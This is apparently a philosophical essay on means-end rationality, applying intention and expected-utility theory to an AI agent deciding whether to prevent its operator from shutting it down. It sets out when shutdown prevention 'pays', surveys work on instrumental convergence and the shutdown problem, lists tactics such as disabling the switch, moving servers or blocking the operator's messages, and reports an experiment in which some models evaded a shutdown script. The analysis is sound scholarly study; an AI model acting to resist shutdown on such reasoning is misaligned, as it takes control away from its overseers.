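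Núñez answers this reply while discussing a different case. A fisherman hears on the radio that a storm is coming, and believes that he will survive only if he reaches the shore before it does. From long experience he also believes that he won't, though there is a slight chance that he will. Everyone agrees that he may rationally aim to get back. He will stick to this goal without constantly reconsidering it, he won't stay out to catch more fish, and he will start the motor at once if he thinks he has to. Philosophers usually identify an intention by these same dispositions. If he can rationally have them all, Núñez sees no reason to deny that he can rationally intend to get back.

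One could answer that an intention also disposes an agent to make further plans on the assumption that it will succeed. Núñez's counterexample is a tightrope walker who intends to cross and believes he will. If he planned on that assumption, a safety net would be pointless, but he sets one up because his life is at stake.

I don't think this fully answers the objection. The tightrope walker drops the assumption of success for one dangerous decision, but he can still arrange to meet someone for dinner afterwards. In one of Alonso's examples, a person who intends to visit New York next weekend assumes that he will be there, and so arranges a walk in Central Park and dinner with an old friend. The fisherman's commitment guides his search for means, but he can't sensibly make other plans on the assumption that he will reach the shore.

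### Settled objectives

Bratman allows for commitments like this with his notion of a *settled objective*, an end that an agent is committed to pursuing but doesn't strictly intend. On his view, getting into each of two law schools is a settled objective for someone who applies to both knowing that they won't both admit her. She is committed to getting into each, so she writes the essays and meets the deadlines. But if she intended to get into each, she would have two intentions that she knew couldn't both succeed, and they couldn't form part of one coherent plan.

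The applicant is still under pressure to take necessary means. Suppose she believes one school will admit her only if she sends it a transcript today, and she refuses to send one. She can give up on that school, but she can't coherently go on pursuing a place there. The pressure applies to each objective separately and doesn't require her to make the two consistent. She shouldn't rent a flat near either school on the assumption that she will get in.

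An example of Richard Holton's, which Archer describes in detail in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, supports this. You have to return or renew some library books by the end of the day. You plan to drop them off on your way home but may well forget, so you also plan to renew them online, for which you need your laptop. You can't do both, since returning the books rules out renewing them. Still, as long as you have both plans, it would be irrational to leave either the books or the laptop at work. An intention to *return or renew* the books can't explain this, because neither the books nor the laptop is necessary to fulfil it. The pressure to pack both comes from the two plans taken separately.

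Archer concludes that you intend to *try* to return the books and intend to try to renew them. He also doubts that any attitude could be subject to means-end coherence but not to a demand for consistency. The law-school case seems to me to count against this, since the applicant's two objectives are inconsistent, yet refusing to send the transcript still conflicts with one of them.

Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, treats such cases differently. He starts from Bratman's version of the video game, in which the player can't hit both targets but is more likely to win if she shoots at both. On his norm, intending two ends is irrational only if the agent believes that *intending* one of them would prevent the other. The player doesn't believe this, because she may well miss. If one target were so easy that she was sure to hit it, shooting at it would ruin her attempt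 on the other. By this standard the applicant can intend to get into both schools, since intending to get into one won't keep her out of the other. If so, we might not need a separate category of settled objectives.

Calling Coco's survival an aim doesn't save the original requirement. If the vet's aim is a settled objective, she is still under pressure to take the means she believes necessary for it, yet she declines the transplant. A defender could avoid the counterexample only by saying that aims don't create this pressure at all, but then the applicant could coherently refuse to send her transcript. It seems better to accept Núñez's repair and apply it to both intentions and settled objectives.

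### Thirty small risks

The vet believes that a means is necessary but can rationally leave it out. In the converse case, no means is necessary, but leaving them all out seems reckless. Suppose an organiser intends to hold an open-air concert on Saturday. Any of thirty things could stop it, such as a generator failing or a van breaking down. Each has a 0.02 chance of happening, independently of the others, and nothing else can go wrong. Each risk has one precaution that would eliminate it.

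| Precautions taken | Chance that the concert goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.98²⁹ ≈ 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 |
| 30 | 1 |

No single precaution is necessary, since the concert may well go ahead without it. Taking at least one precaution isn't necessary either, because the concert has a 0.55 chance of going ahead even if she takes none. So the necessary-means requirement doesn't apply to any one precaution or any set of them.

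She might argue that her plan is already complete. She believes that the generator will work, that the van will arrive and so on, and she may conclude that nothing will go wrong. This is the mistake behind the preface paradox, in which a historian believes every claim in her long book but sensibly admits in the preface that at least one of them is false. Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, extends the paradox from beliefs to intentions. In Goldstein's example, Susan can afford only nineteen tickets but makes detailed plans to visit twenty cathedrals, because she is quite sure that a strike or a closure will prevent one of the visits. Goldstein thinks she rationally intends each visit, though she also intends not to make all twenty.

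Goldstein proposes that intentions come in degrees that should obey the laws of probability, so an agent can intend each step strongly but the whole sequence only weakly. This may describe the organiser well, but it doesn't imply that she should take precautions. Goldstein also concedes that someone can intend very strongly to do something extremely difficult, so a low chance of success doesn't by itself make an intention weak.

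If the organiser treats all thirty risks as open, her plan no longer succeeds in every open possibility. But on the reading of Bratman that I favour, her plan has a gap only if she believes it now needs a further step, and a 0.55 chance of success gives her no grounds for believing this. A stricter reading would require her plan to succeed in every open possibility, so she would have to take all thirty precautions.

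Some views of intention do require a set of precautions. On the version of cognitivism that required the marathon runner to train, the organiser must be at least 0.9 confident of success, so she must take at least twenty-five precautions, in any combination, or give up her intention. Alonso discusses weaker views, on which intending involves only some credence in success. If any credence above zero is enough, as David Pears thinks, she needn't take any precautions. If her credence must exceed 0.5, she still needn't take any, but with thirty-five risks her chance of success without precautions would be 0.49, and she would have to take one. It is hard to believe that her rationality depends on such a threshold.

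The necessary-means requirement itself begins to apply when there are many more risks. With two hundred risks, her chance of success without precautions would be only 0.02. She could then believe that the concert will go ahead only if she takes some precautions. If she relied on that belief and still intended to hold the concert, she would be incoherent to take none. But this demand is weak. If belief requires a confidence of 0.9, the requirement stops applying once she has taken eighty-seven precautions, when her chance of success has just passed 0.1. And if she had a strong enough reason to avoid the precautions, she could take the slight chance of success without them, as the vet does.

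So I don't think the organiser's intention requires any set of precautions in the original case. But she may have strong reasons to take many of them, which she could easily miss by considering them one at a time. Each precaution helps only if nothing else stops the concert, so it is worth more when the others are in place. The first adds about 0.011 to her chance of success, the last adds 0.02, and all thirty together add 0.45. Suppose the reason against each precaution has 0.012 of the weight of her reason to hold the concert, and that these weights add up. She would be right to reject any one precaution on its own, but the reasons against all thirty add up to only 0.36, so she has more reason to take them all than to take none. If she rejects them one by one without considering them together, she is responding badly to her reasons, even though her intentions are coherent.

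An agent can also have good reason to take all but one of a set of precautions. Suppose the agent with the report faces thirty such risks, one of which is that the operator will switch it off. If it removes the other twenty-nine and leaves the switch alone, its chance of delivering the report is 0.98.

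## How expected utility treats the same choice

An agent that maximises expected utility would decide whether to remove that last risk by comparing the extra chance of delivering the report with what it would have to give up. It wouldn't matter whether the step was necessary or whether the agent's plan had a gap. In the original case the operator's switch is the only risk, so we can work out exactly when the agent should act.

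### When preventing a shutdown pays

Let p be the chance that the operator switches the agent off if the agent leaves the switch alone. Let V be the value the agent places on finishing the report, S the value it places on a shutdown before the report is finished, and c the cost of preventing the shutdown. Suppose that prevention always works and that the agent pays for it whether or not the operator would have used the switch. The two options then have these expected utilities:

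- Leaving the switch alone: (1 − p)V + pS
- Preventing the shutdown: V − c

Subtracting the first from the second gives p(V − S) − c. So the agent should prevent the shutdown if and only if

p(V − S) > c.

Suppose p is 0.05, V is 100 and S is 0. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 95. If preventing the shutdown lowers utility by 2, prevention has an expected utility of 98, and the agent should do it. If it lowers utility by 8, prevention has an expected utility of 92, and the agent should leave the switch alone. The two options are equal when prevention lowers utility by 5.

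The cost covers everything that counts against prevention in the agent's preferences, which may include an hour of computing and, if the agent cares about it, the operator's loss of control. S covers everything the agent values about the outcome in which it is off. If a colleague would then finish the report a day late, S might be 60, and the break-even cost would fall to 0.05 × 40 = 2. If S equals V, the agent gains nothing from prevention and won't accept any cost for it. If S is higher than V, say 120, the agent has a motive to get itself switched off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 120 = 101 and a certain shutdown is worth 120, so the agent would accept a cost of up to 19 to guarantee shutdown.

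V should be the value of finishing the report on mornings when the operator would have used the switch, because prevention changes the outcome only on those mornings. Suppose the operator would use the switch only after learning that nobody needs the report any more. Finishing it might be worth 100 on an ordinary morning but only 10 on one of those, and then the agent should give up no more than 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for prevention. Using the simple formula means assuming that the operator's reasons for using the switch don't affect what the report is worth.

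### One safeguard after another

Most safeguards lower a risk without removing it. A safeguard that cuts the chance of shutdown from p to q is worth (p − q)(V − S). Suppose the agent can adopt three such safeguards in turn, with V still at 100 and S at 0.

| Cut in the risk of shutdown | Chance of delivery afterwards | Worth of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 per cent | 0.99 | 0.04 × 100 = 4 |
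| 1 to 0.1 per cent | 0.999 | 0.009 × 100 = 0.9 |
| 0.1 per cent to 0 | 1 | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 |

The agent should take only the first two safeguards if each one lowers utility by 0.5, but all three if each lowers it by 0.05. Even when the chance of delivery is already 0.99, expected utility theory recommends another safeguard as long as its expected benefit is greater than the utility it takes away. By contrast, once an agent's plan is complete in Bratman's sense, coherence doesn't require any more steps.

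The agent will give up no more than 5 for all its safeguards combined, however many it takes, because removing the risk entirely is worth only 5 to it. Each safeguard against a single risk also becomes less valuable as others are added, whereas the concert organiser's precautions became more valuable because each dealt with a different risk.

Expected utility theory can also tell an agent when to stop looking for safeguards, if finding and assessing them takes effort. If assessing the second safeguard would reduce the agent's utility by 1, the agent does better not to look into it, since the most it could gain is 0.9. But this limit depends on how much effort thinking takes, so an agent that thinks faster and with less effort should look into more safeguards, even if its end and its chance of success haven't changed.

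### How this differs from what an intention requires

The condition p(V − S) > c determines what the agent should do only when it has two options. Suppose the agent could instead spend the same hour checking the report's figures, which would raise the expected utility of its morning from 95 to 99. Preventing the shutdown at a cost of 2 would raise it only to 98. The agent should therefore check the figures and not prevent the shutdown, even though prevention meets the condition. Expected utility theory compares whole options, so a new option can make a step unwise without affecting how well that step serves the end. By contrast, a necessary means to delivering the report stays necessary however many other things the agent could do with its morning.

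Expected utility also varies with the stakes. If the report were worth 1,000, the break-even cost would be 50, and the agent should accept the cost of 8 that was too high before. Neither Broome's formula nor Brunero's has a term for the value of the end, so the necessary-means requirement applies equally to trivial and vital reports. The two approaches also treat probability differently. As p rises from 0.05 to 1, the break-even cost rises steadily from 5 to 100, with no jump at the point where prevention becomes necessary.

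Perhaps the most important difference is what happens when the agent gives up its end. An agent can always comply with a wide-scope requirement by dropping the intention. But dropping it doesn't change what an expected-utility maximiser should do if its preferences, which V and S measure, stay the same. If it still values a finished report at 100 and a shutdown at 0, it should still give up 2 units of utility to prevent the shutdown. Conversely, two agents can have the same intention to deliver the report and the same beliefs about the switch, yet differ over whether to prevent a shutdown because one of them minds it much less.

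### Do most goals favour staying on?

So far we have stipulated the agent's preferences. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can often predict, without knowing an agent's goals in detail, that it will want to survive. If a goal extends some way into the future, the agent can often make it more likely to be achieved by surviving to work on it. The agent therefore has an instrumental reason to survive, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

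Bostrom hedges this claim by saying that agents would care about survival "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions". He adds that software agents that can copy themselves may not need to preserve any particular copy, because another with the same goals can carry on. If the agent with the report had a copy ready to finish the job, S would be close to V, and the agent would have little to gain from protecting itself.

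In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, including survival, because these would help achieve a wide range of goals. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the risk of failure. In the notation used here, the usefulness of survival implies only that V is greater than S. To show that an agent will pursue survival, one must also show that p(V − S) is greater than c and that no other option is better.

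Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction and adds that agents have more than one goal. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with such values would include the harm of a preventive act in c.

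Gallow tests the thesis on a superintelligent agent called Sia, who maximises expected utility. A function assigns each possible world a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Since we know nothing about these desires, Gallow treats the numbers as independent random variables, each distributed symmetrically around the same expected value. Gallow also assumes that Sia faces "grand world" decisions, in which the description of a world includes the act that led to it, so she can care about whether she tampered with a switch as well as whether she ends up on or off.

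On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts to the other. If her only options are to prevent a shutdown or leave the switch alone, the chance that she prevents it is one half.

When there are more than two options, some can be more likely than others. If the numbers come from a single normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of an act's possible outcomes. An act with a certain outcome scores 1, whether it prevents the shutdown or causes it, and leaving the switch alone scores √(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.95. If Sia has all three options, her chance of preventing the shutdown is about 33.6 per cent, the same as her chance of causing it, and her chance of leaving the switch alone is about 32.9 per cent, so the bias is tiny and doesn't favour staying on.

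Gallow finds another bias when Sia has to make choices in sequence. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If she thinks ahead, she compares the first prize with the best of the later ones. If there are ten prizes, and we have no reason to expect her to prefer any particular one, she has only a one in ten chance of taking the first. She is therefore biased towards acts that leave her more choices. Since a shutdown normally ends an agent's choices, this seems to support Bostrom.

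Gallow replies that the option that leaves an agent more choices is not always the one most likely to keep it alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives the roulette, she faces the same choice again. Playing leaves more choices open, so she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, all else equal. A bias towards having more choices is therefore different from a bias towards staying alive. But the case is unusual because the safe option also ends her choices, whereas the agent with the report can go on choosing only if it stays on.

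The last bias Gallow describes is towards keeping one's present desires, and he accepts that Sia may resist a shutdown meant to change those desires. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of it. He also assumes an expected-utility maximiser with random preferences, but he assumes less about how they are distributed. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, no pattern of utilities can be ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares situations by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) they make available. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it.

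Survival fits this pattern on an assumption that Tarsney calls a modest idealisation. The assumption is that a destroyed agent has only one lottery, the one that results from its doing nothing, and that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. So if surviving requires no sacrifice, it never leaves an agent worse off and usually leaves it better off, which means that V can't be lower than S. Tarsney adds that the agent may accept some sacrifice or risk to get the larger set of lotteries. It certainly will if the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction and the risk is small enough.

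Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney comes from how they describe outcomes. For Tarsney, an agent that survives and does nothing can reach the same outcome as one that is destroyed. In Gallow's grand worlds these are different outcomes, and his agent, Sia, might prefer the one in which she is off. Suppose an agent that stays on can bring about any of four outcomes, one of which is doing nothing, and that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. On Tarsney's description there are only those four outcomes, and the agent never strictly prefers a shutdown. On Gallow's, shutdown is a fifth outcome, and the agent has a one in five chance of preferring it to anything it could do by staying on. On both descriptions, staying on is more likely to be the better choice for an agent we know nothing about, provided that the agent gives up nothing by staying on.

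It is harder to say how much such an agent would give up to stay on. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict what a random agent will choose, because the choice depends on the kind of preferences it has. An agent that finds most outcomes almost ideal mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes poor wants a better chance of the few good ones. The first agent would probably find S nearly as good as V and wouldn't sacrifice much to prevent a shutdown. Tarsney also allows that an agent might have an aversion to seeking power for its own sake, but he points out that if we don't know its preferences, we have no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction.

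Thorstad criticises another argument for expecting agents to avoid shutdown, which rests on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They represent shutdown as a single state that an agent can't leave, and show that if we permute the rewards attached to different states, most permutations favour acts that keep more states within reach. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same result implies that most permutations favour entering it. If someone objects that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, then we can't learn much from counting states, and representing shutdown as a single state isn't good evidence that agents would avoid it.

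Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its actual preferences, not on permutations of them. This seems right about the agent with the report. Someone gave it a task, so its preferences aren't a random draw, and if it values finishing the task far more than being off, p(V − S) is well above zero. Gallow's figure of one half describes our ignorance about Sia and gives no reassurance about an agent built to finish its tasks. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise note that his result assumes total ignorance of an agent's goals, and they say the strength of convergence arguments is still being investigated.

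### Thornley's shutdown problem

If we know that an agent has goals, we might try to choose its preferences so that it leaves the switch alone. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) explains why this is difficult. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about this problem, which apply to a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers.

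His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. These acts affect nothing except the probability of a press, so manipulation costs nothing. The theorem assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would choose next.
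- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, other things being equal.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between lotteries it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive, so that if it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- It prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

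Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one. This matches what the formula implies when c is zero. The result depends largely on the last condition, which Thornley calls Better Chances, because it turns a preference for an outcome into a preference for every increase in its probability. Better Chances applies to preferences, and neither the necessary-means requirement nor the sufficient-means requirement imposes a similar condition on intentions.

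Setting S equal to V, so that the agent doesn't care whether anyone presses the button, avoids the result only in special cases, as Thornley's second theorem shows. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it always prefers more facts to fewer when the shutdown comes at the same time. It might discover zero to five facts before an early shutdown, and the same before a late one. Of the 36 ways of pairing an early shutdown with a late one, the agent can be indifferent in at most six.

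The same thing happens with reports. If the designers set the value of a shutdown at 100, the agent is indifferent between a shutdown and finishing a report worth 100. But if the report is worth 120, the agent would give up as much as 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit of value to prevent a shutdown, and if the report is worth 80, it would prefer to be shut down.

The third theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to manipulate. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and don't depend on the other options available. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories if it achieves its goals to the same extent at each step in both and any shutdown comes at the same time. Finally, the agent must be patient enough to give up some success now for more later. In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50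 at the first, and doesn't care whether a shutdown comes straight after the 50 facts or one empty step later. So it would give up the 50 facts to delay a shutdown and discover the 101. A more patient agent would give up more, and Thornley worries that agents generally have to be patient to be useful.

Thornley considers giving the agent an aversion to manipulating the button, which amounts to raising c. He doubts this would be reliable, because training might produce an aversion only to the kinds of manipulation the designers thought of, or one too weak to deter the agent when the opportunity is unusually good. In the running case, an aversion worth 8 is enough when the break-even cost is 5, but not when the report is worth 1,000 and the break-even cost is 50.

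Thornley is more interested in agents with incomplete preferences, an idea he was still working on when the paper appeared. Such an agent might prefer neither finishing the report nor a shutdown, yet not be indifferent between them, and a slight improvement to one needn't make the agent prefer it. An expected-utility maximiser can't have incomplete preferences, because it assigns every outcome a number and can therefore always compare them.

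### Weighing inside a plan

An agent of the kind Bratman describes acts on plans, but it still faces this pressure because it uses its desires and degrees of confidence to decide how to carry them out. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlines an architecture for a rational agent with limited resources that includes both means-end reasoning and the weighing of competing alternatives. A major role of the agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

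An agent needn't consider options that don't bear on any problem its plans have set. Plans also rule out some options, as Bratman's plan to meet a friend ruled out the afternoon limo. He calls this a "filter of admissibility" in *The Stability of Intentions*. In the 1988 architecture, the filter by default excludes options that conflict with existing plans, but some can override the default and be considered anyway.

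Suppose the agent with the report works like this. If its plan has no gap, means-end reasoning won't lead it to look for ways of preventing a shutdown, though it might still notice one. If it has a separate plan to leave the operator's controls alone, the filter will normally exclude the option before the agent weighs it. An expected-utility maximiser that considered the same option would take it, for a net gain of 3 after subtracting its disutility of 2. The planner forgoes that gain but avoids the deliberation. If the report were worth 1,000, the net gain would be 48, and an override sensitive to high stakes might let the option through.

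If preventing the shutdown doesn't conflict with any of the agent's plans, the filter lets the option through, and the agent weighs it like any other. With V at 100, S at 0 and prevention reducing utility by 2, the agent prefers to prevent the shutdown, just as it would if it had no plans. The planning requirements didn't create this preference, since the plan was complete without the extra step, but they don't remove it either.

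The agent's preferences can also affect how it fills a gap in its plan. Suppose it still has to decide where to run. The risk of shutdown is 0.05 on its usual server and 0.01 on another, but using the other server lowers the utility by 2. Either server would do, so the sufficient-means requirement obliges the agent to settle on one but doesn't favour either. Its preferences favour the other server, with an expected utility of 97 against 95. By choosing that server, the agent would make its own shutdown less likely through an ordinary choice between two ways of getting its work done. If it valued a shutdown as highly as a finished report, it would stay on the usual server to avoid the loss of 2.

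## Whether preventing a possible shutdown is ever a required means

An agent that picks the safer server does so because of its preferences. Suppose we leave those aside and know only the agent's intention to deliver the report by noon and its beliefs about the switch. Someone could still argue that it must prevent a shutdown, because an agent that isn't running can't deliver anything.

### From the report to the switch

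This thought is common in writing about artificial intelligence. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the need for self-preservation to the fact that, in nearly all futures in which a system achieves its goal, the system is presumably still working at the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the connection stricter. If a goal needs some period of continued operation, a shutdown before that period is over "lowers attainment by entailment". Applied to our agent, the argument would go like this:

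1. The agent intends to deliver the report by noon.
2. The report will arrive by noon only if the agent keeps running.
3. So the agent must intend to keep running.
4. So the agent must intend to prevent a shutdown.

The example stipulates (1), but (2) needs qualifying. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, continued operation is no use to a system if its task is complete or another system may take over. If our agent's end is only that the operator has the report by noon, a copy could deliver it. If its end is to be the one that delivers it, the agent does have to run, but only until it has sent the report, and not necessarily without a break. If the operator switches it off at nine and on again at ten, and the remaining work takes an hour, it can still deliver by noon. So (2) should require only that the agent run long enough before noon to finish.

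Even with (2) corrected, (3) doesn't follow. A necessary *condition* of an end is anything without which the end won't come about, but a necessary *means* is something the agent can do. The report won't arrive by noon unless the building stays up and the power station keeps generating, and the agent needn't intend either of these. The agent might have more influence over its own running than over the power station, but that isn't enough to require it to intend to keep running. Most programs keep running without intending anything. Just as the dentist needn't intend pain that she expects anyway, the agent needn't intend to keep running unless it believes that it won't keep running without that intention.

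A defender of the argument could say that running is a precondition of delivering, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts fulfilling a precondition as a means. But the encyclopedia's example is registering for a conference, which the attendee has to do herself. Somebody also has to unlock the hall before she can attend, and she can leave that to the organisers.

Now suppose the agent does have to intend to keep running, because its server goes to sleep unless the agent sends it a signal every ten minutes. Even then, (4) doesn't follow. The agent will run until noon only if no shutdown succeeds before then, but there may be no shutdown simply because nobody tries to switch it off. The agent estimates that nobody tries on 95 mornings out of 100. Similarly, a house will stand until Sunday only if no fire destroys it, but it can stand until then without its owner ever putting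 out a fire.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a version of the argument with a weaker premise, that self-preservation would *increase agents' chances* of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The argument concludes that agents are likely to pursue self-preservation, and so to avoid shutdown. This premise is easier to defend than a claim about necessity, but it makes prevention only a helpful means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a system that prefers to continue doesn't resist shutdown unless it also has some way of affecting the interruption and a policy of using it.

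We can repair the argument by replacing (2) with the agent's belief that it will deliver the report only if it now intends to prevent a shutdown. The necessary-means requirement then applies. But to have good grounds for this belief, the agent would have to think that a shutdown is coming before it can finish, that there is no other way to deliver the report, and that it can't leave the matter until later.

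### Four mornings

The table compares four mornings the agent might face. It uses the reading of the sufficient-means requirement under which a plan has a gap only if the agent believes it now needs a further step.

| The agent's situation | Necessary-means requirement | Sufficient-means requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown is merely possible | Doesn't cover prevention, because the report may arrive without it | Met by a plan to write the report and send it |
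| The agent expects a shutdown at eleven but can finish by half past ten | Doesn't cover prevention, because the agent can finish first | Met if the agent settles in time on finishing early |
| The agent is certain of a shutdown at ten unless it prevents it, and has no other way to deliver the report | Applies: intend prevention, or give up the end or the belief | Applies: settle on some way of preventing the shutdown, or give up the end or the belief |
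| The agent's end is to finish unless told to stop | Doesn't cover preventing a shutdown that the operator orders | Met by a plan to finish, and to stop if told |

When a shutdown is merely possible, a higher probability doesn't by itself make preventing it a required means. If the agent thought the chance of a shutdown was 0.6, it might no longer believe that it would deliver the report, but it could still deliver it without touching the switch. It might decide that its plan now had to deal with the risk, and then it would have to choose a way to do so, but working faster might be enough.

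An expected shutdown can change an agent's plan even if the agent needn't prevent it. Suppose the agent had meant to finish at a quarter to twelve, then learns that the operator will switch it off at eleven. It now needs a new plan. It could finish by half past ten or try to stay on past eleven, and neither plan is more coherent than the other. If it chooses to finish early, its intention doesn't require anything more. Tenenbaum makes the general point about long activities in *Rational Powers in Action III: Instrumental Rationality and Indeterminate Ends*, where he rejects any demand to pursue "something beyond the sufficient means to my end".

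The agent can lose the chance to finish before the shutdown. If it dawdles until a quarter to eleven with half an hour of work left, it can no longer finish in time, and preventing the shutdown may have become necessary. The necessary-means requirement would then apply because the agent had failed to act soon enough, like the baker who listens to the radio until his eggs turn to mush. Late material could have the same effect without any fault of the agent's. If the report needs figures that come in at half past eleven, the agent can't finish early however hard it works.

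The requirement applies to prevention when the agent is certain of a shutdown and has no way around it. Suppose an agent intends to deliver a report by noon, but the operator has announced that it will switch the agent off at ten. The agent believes that the report will need another hour after that, that nobody else can write it, and that the operator won't switch the agent back on before noon. The agent can't coherently keep this intention and these beliefs without intending to do something about the shutdown.

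Even when an agent must prevent its shutdown to achieve its end, it may not have to do so in any particular way. Shutdown prevention includes any act that makes it less likely that someone will switch the agent off, such as asking the operator to wait an hour. If the operator might agree, the agent doesn't have to disable the switch. If the agent is sure that the operator would refuse, it may still have several options, such as disabling the switch or moving to another server. Neither is necessary, because the other would do. The necessary-means requirement then covers only preventing the shutdown somehow, and the sufficient-means requirement covers settling on a way to do it.

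The agent must also be certain of its belief, or at least prepared to rely on it. If it thinks there is a slight chance that the operator will forget, its position is like that of Núñez's vet. It can treat that possibility as open, leave the switch alone for a good reason, and carry on writing.

### Finishing unless told to stop

Suppose the operator asked for the report by noon "unless I tell you to stop", and the agent adopted exactly this end. If the operator tells it at ten to stop, and it does, it hasn't failed to do anything it intended. Preventing the shutdown isn't a means to its end at all, because its end doesn't include a report written after such an order.

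This end is better understood as conditional. The agent intends to deliver the report if the operator doesn't tell it to stop, and it isn't trying to bring that condition about. Similarly, a person who intends to play tennis if it doesn't rain isn't trying to influence the weather. The alternative is that the agent intends to make it true that *either it delivers the report or the operator tells it to stop*. But it could then achieve its end by annoying the operator until the order came, which isn't what the operator wanted.

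Thorstad uses a similar distinction between unconditional and conditional preferences. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than not. But if he asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. He argues from this example that we can't infer what an agent will do when asked to shut down from what it would prefer if nobody had asked.

The example also suggests that an agent with a conditional end could still try to avoid being told to stop. Thorstad allows that the dog may like best the walk on which nobody says anything and it gets to eat. A clever dog with these preferences might stay out of earshot. Similarly, an agent that intends to finish a report unless told to stop isn't required to block the operator's messages, but doing so is consistent with its end, because if it never receives the order, it finishes the report as it intended.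 To rule out blocking them, the agent would need a further commitment, such as an intention to make sure the operator can reach it.

The condition also covers only some shutdowns. A power cut or a cleaner pulling out the wrong plug isn't an order to stop. If the agent foresees one of these, its end still includes delivering the report, and whether it must do anything depends on whether the shutdown is merely possible, avoidable by finishing early, or certain. The case is less clear when the operator switches the agent off without saying anything. An agent that counted itself as "told" only after a spoken order would be following the words of the instruction but missing its purpose.

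Thorstad reports an experiment that bears on whether an instruction can add such a condition in practice. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models work through a list of maths problems, and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still managed to answer further problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When a prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the request took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2 per cent.

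These results would make sense if the first two models' goal changed from "solve the problems" to "solve the problems unless told to stop". They would make just as much sense if the models acquired a second, more important goal of obeying the request. The experiment measured behaviour, and we would need more evidence to show that the models had either kind of intention.

### What "required" means when prevention is necessary

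The agent that is certain of a shutdown at ten and has no other way to deliver the report is required to prevent the shutdown only in a wide-scope sense. If it keeps its end and its belief, it is incoherent unless it intends to prevent the shutdown, but it can also comply with the requirement by giving up the end. It doesn't follow that the agent should prevent the shutdown, or even that it has any reason to.

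The Stanford Encyclopedia has an example in which a college could have a better policy, but only if someone kills an old don who vetoes every change. Having to kill him seems a strong reason against pursuing the policy, and nobody would conclude that he ought to die. In the same way, if the agent can deliver the report only by overriding the operator, this may be a strong reason to stop trying to deliver it.

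Preventing the shutdown would make the agent coherent in one respect, but perhaps not overall. The encyclopedia's example is a man who wants health above all but intends, out of habit, to have a smoke. If he also intends to light up, his attitudes fit together locally, but they would fit together better if he gave up the smoke. The agent might intend to leave the operator's controls alone. It would then be inconsistent if it also intended to disable the switch, and incoherent about means if it didn't. To resolve the conflict, it must give up one of these intentions or revise its beliefs, and the necessary-means requirement doesn't determine which.

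The agent can stop intending to deliver the report by noon and still care about it. It can intend instead to leave the best draft it can by ten, with notes for whoever takes over. It has a sufficient means to this new end without touching the switch.

### Can a committed agent drop its end?

Letting the agent drop its end may seem too easy. The agent is committed to delivering the report, intentions are supposed to resist reconsideration, and it has learned nothing against the report itself. If it may drop its end as soon as the means become awkward, its commitment seems to make no difference. *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality* (Cullity 2008) describes two forceful thoughts behind the debate, one of which is that our decisions surely make a difference to what it is rational for us to do. So perhaps dropping the end is not a real option, and a committed agent must prevent the shutdown.

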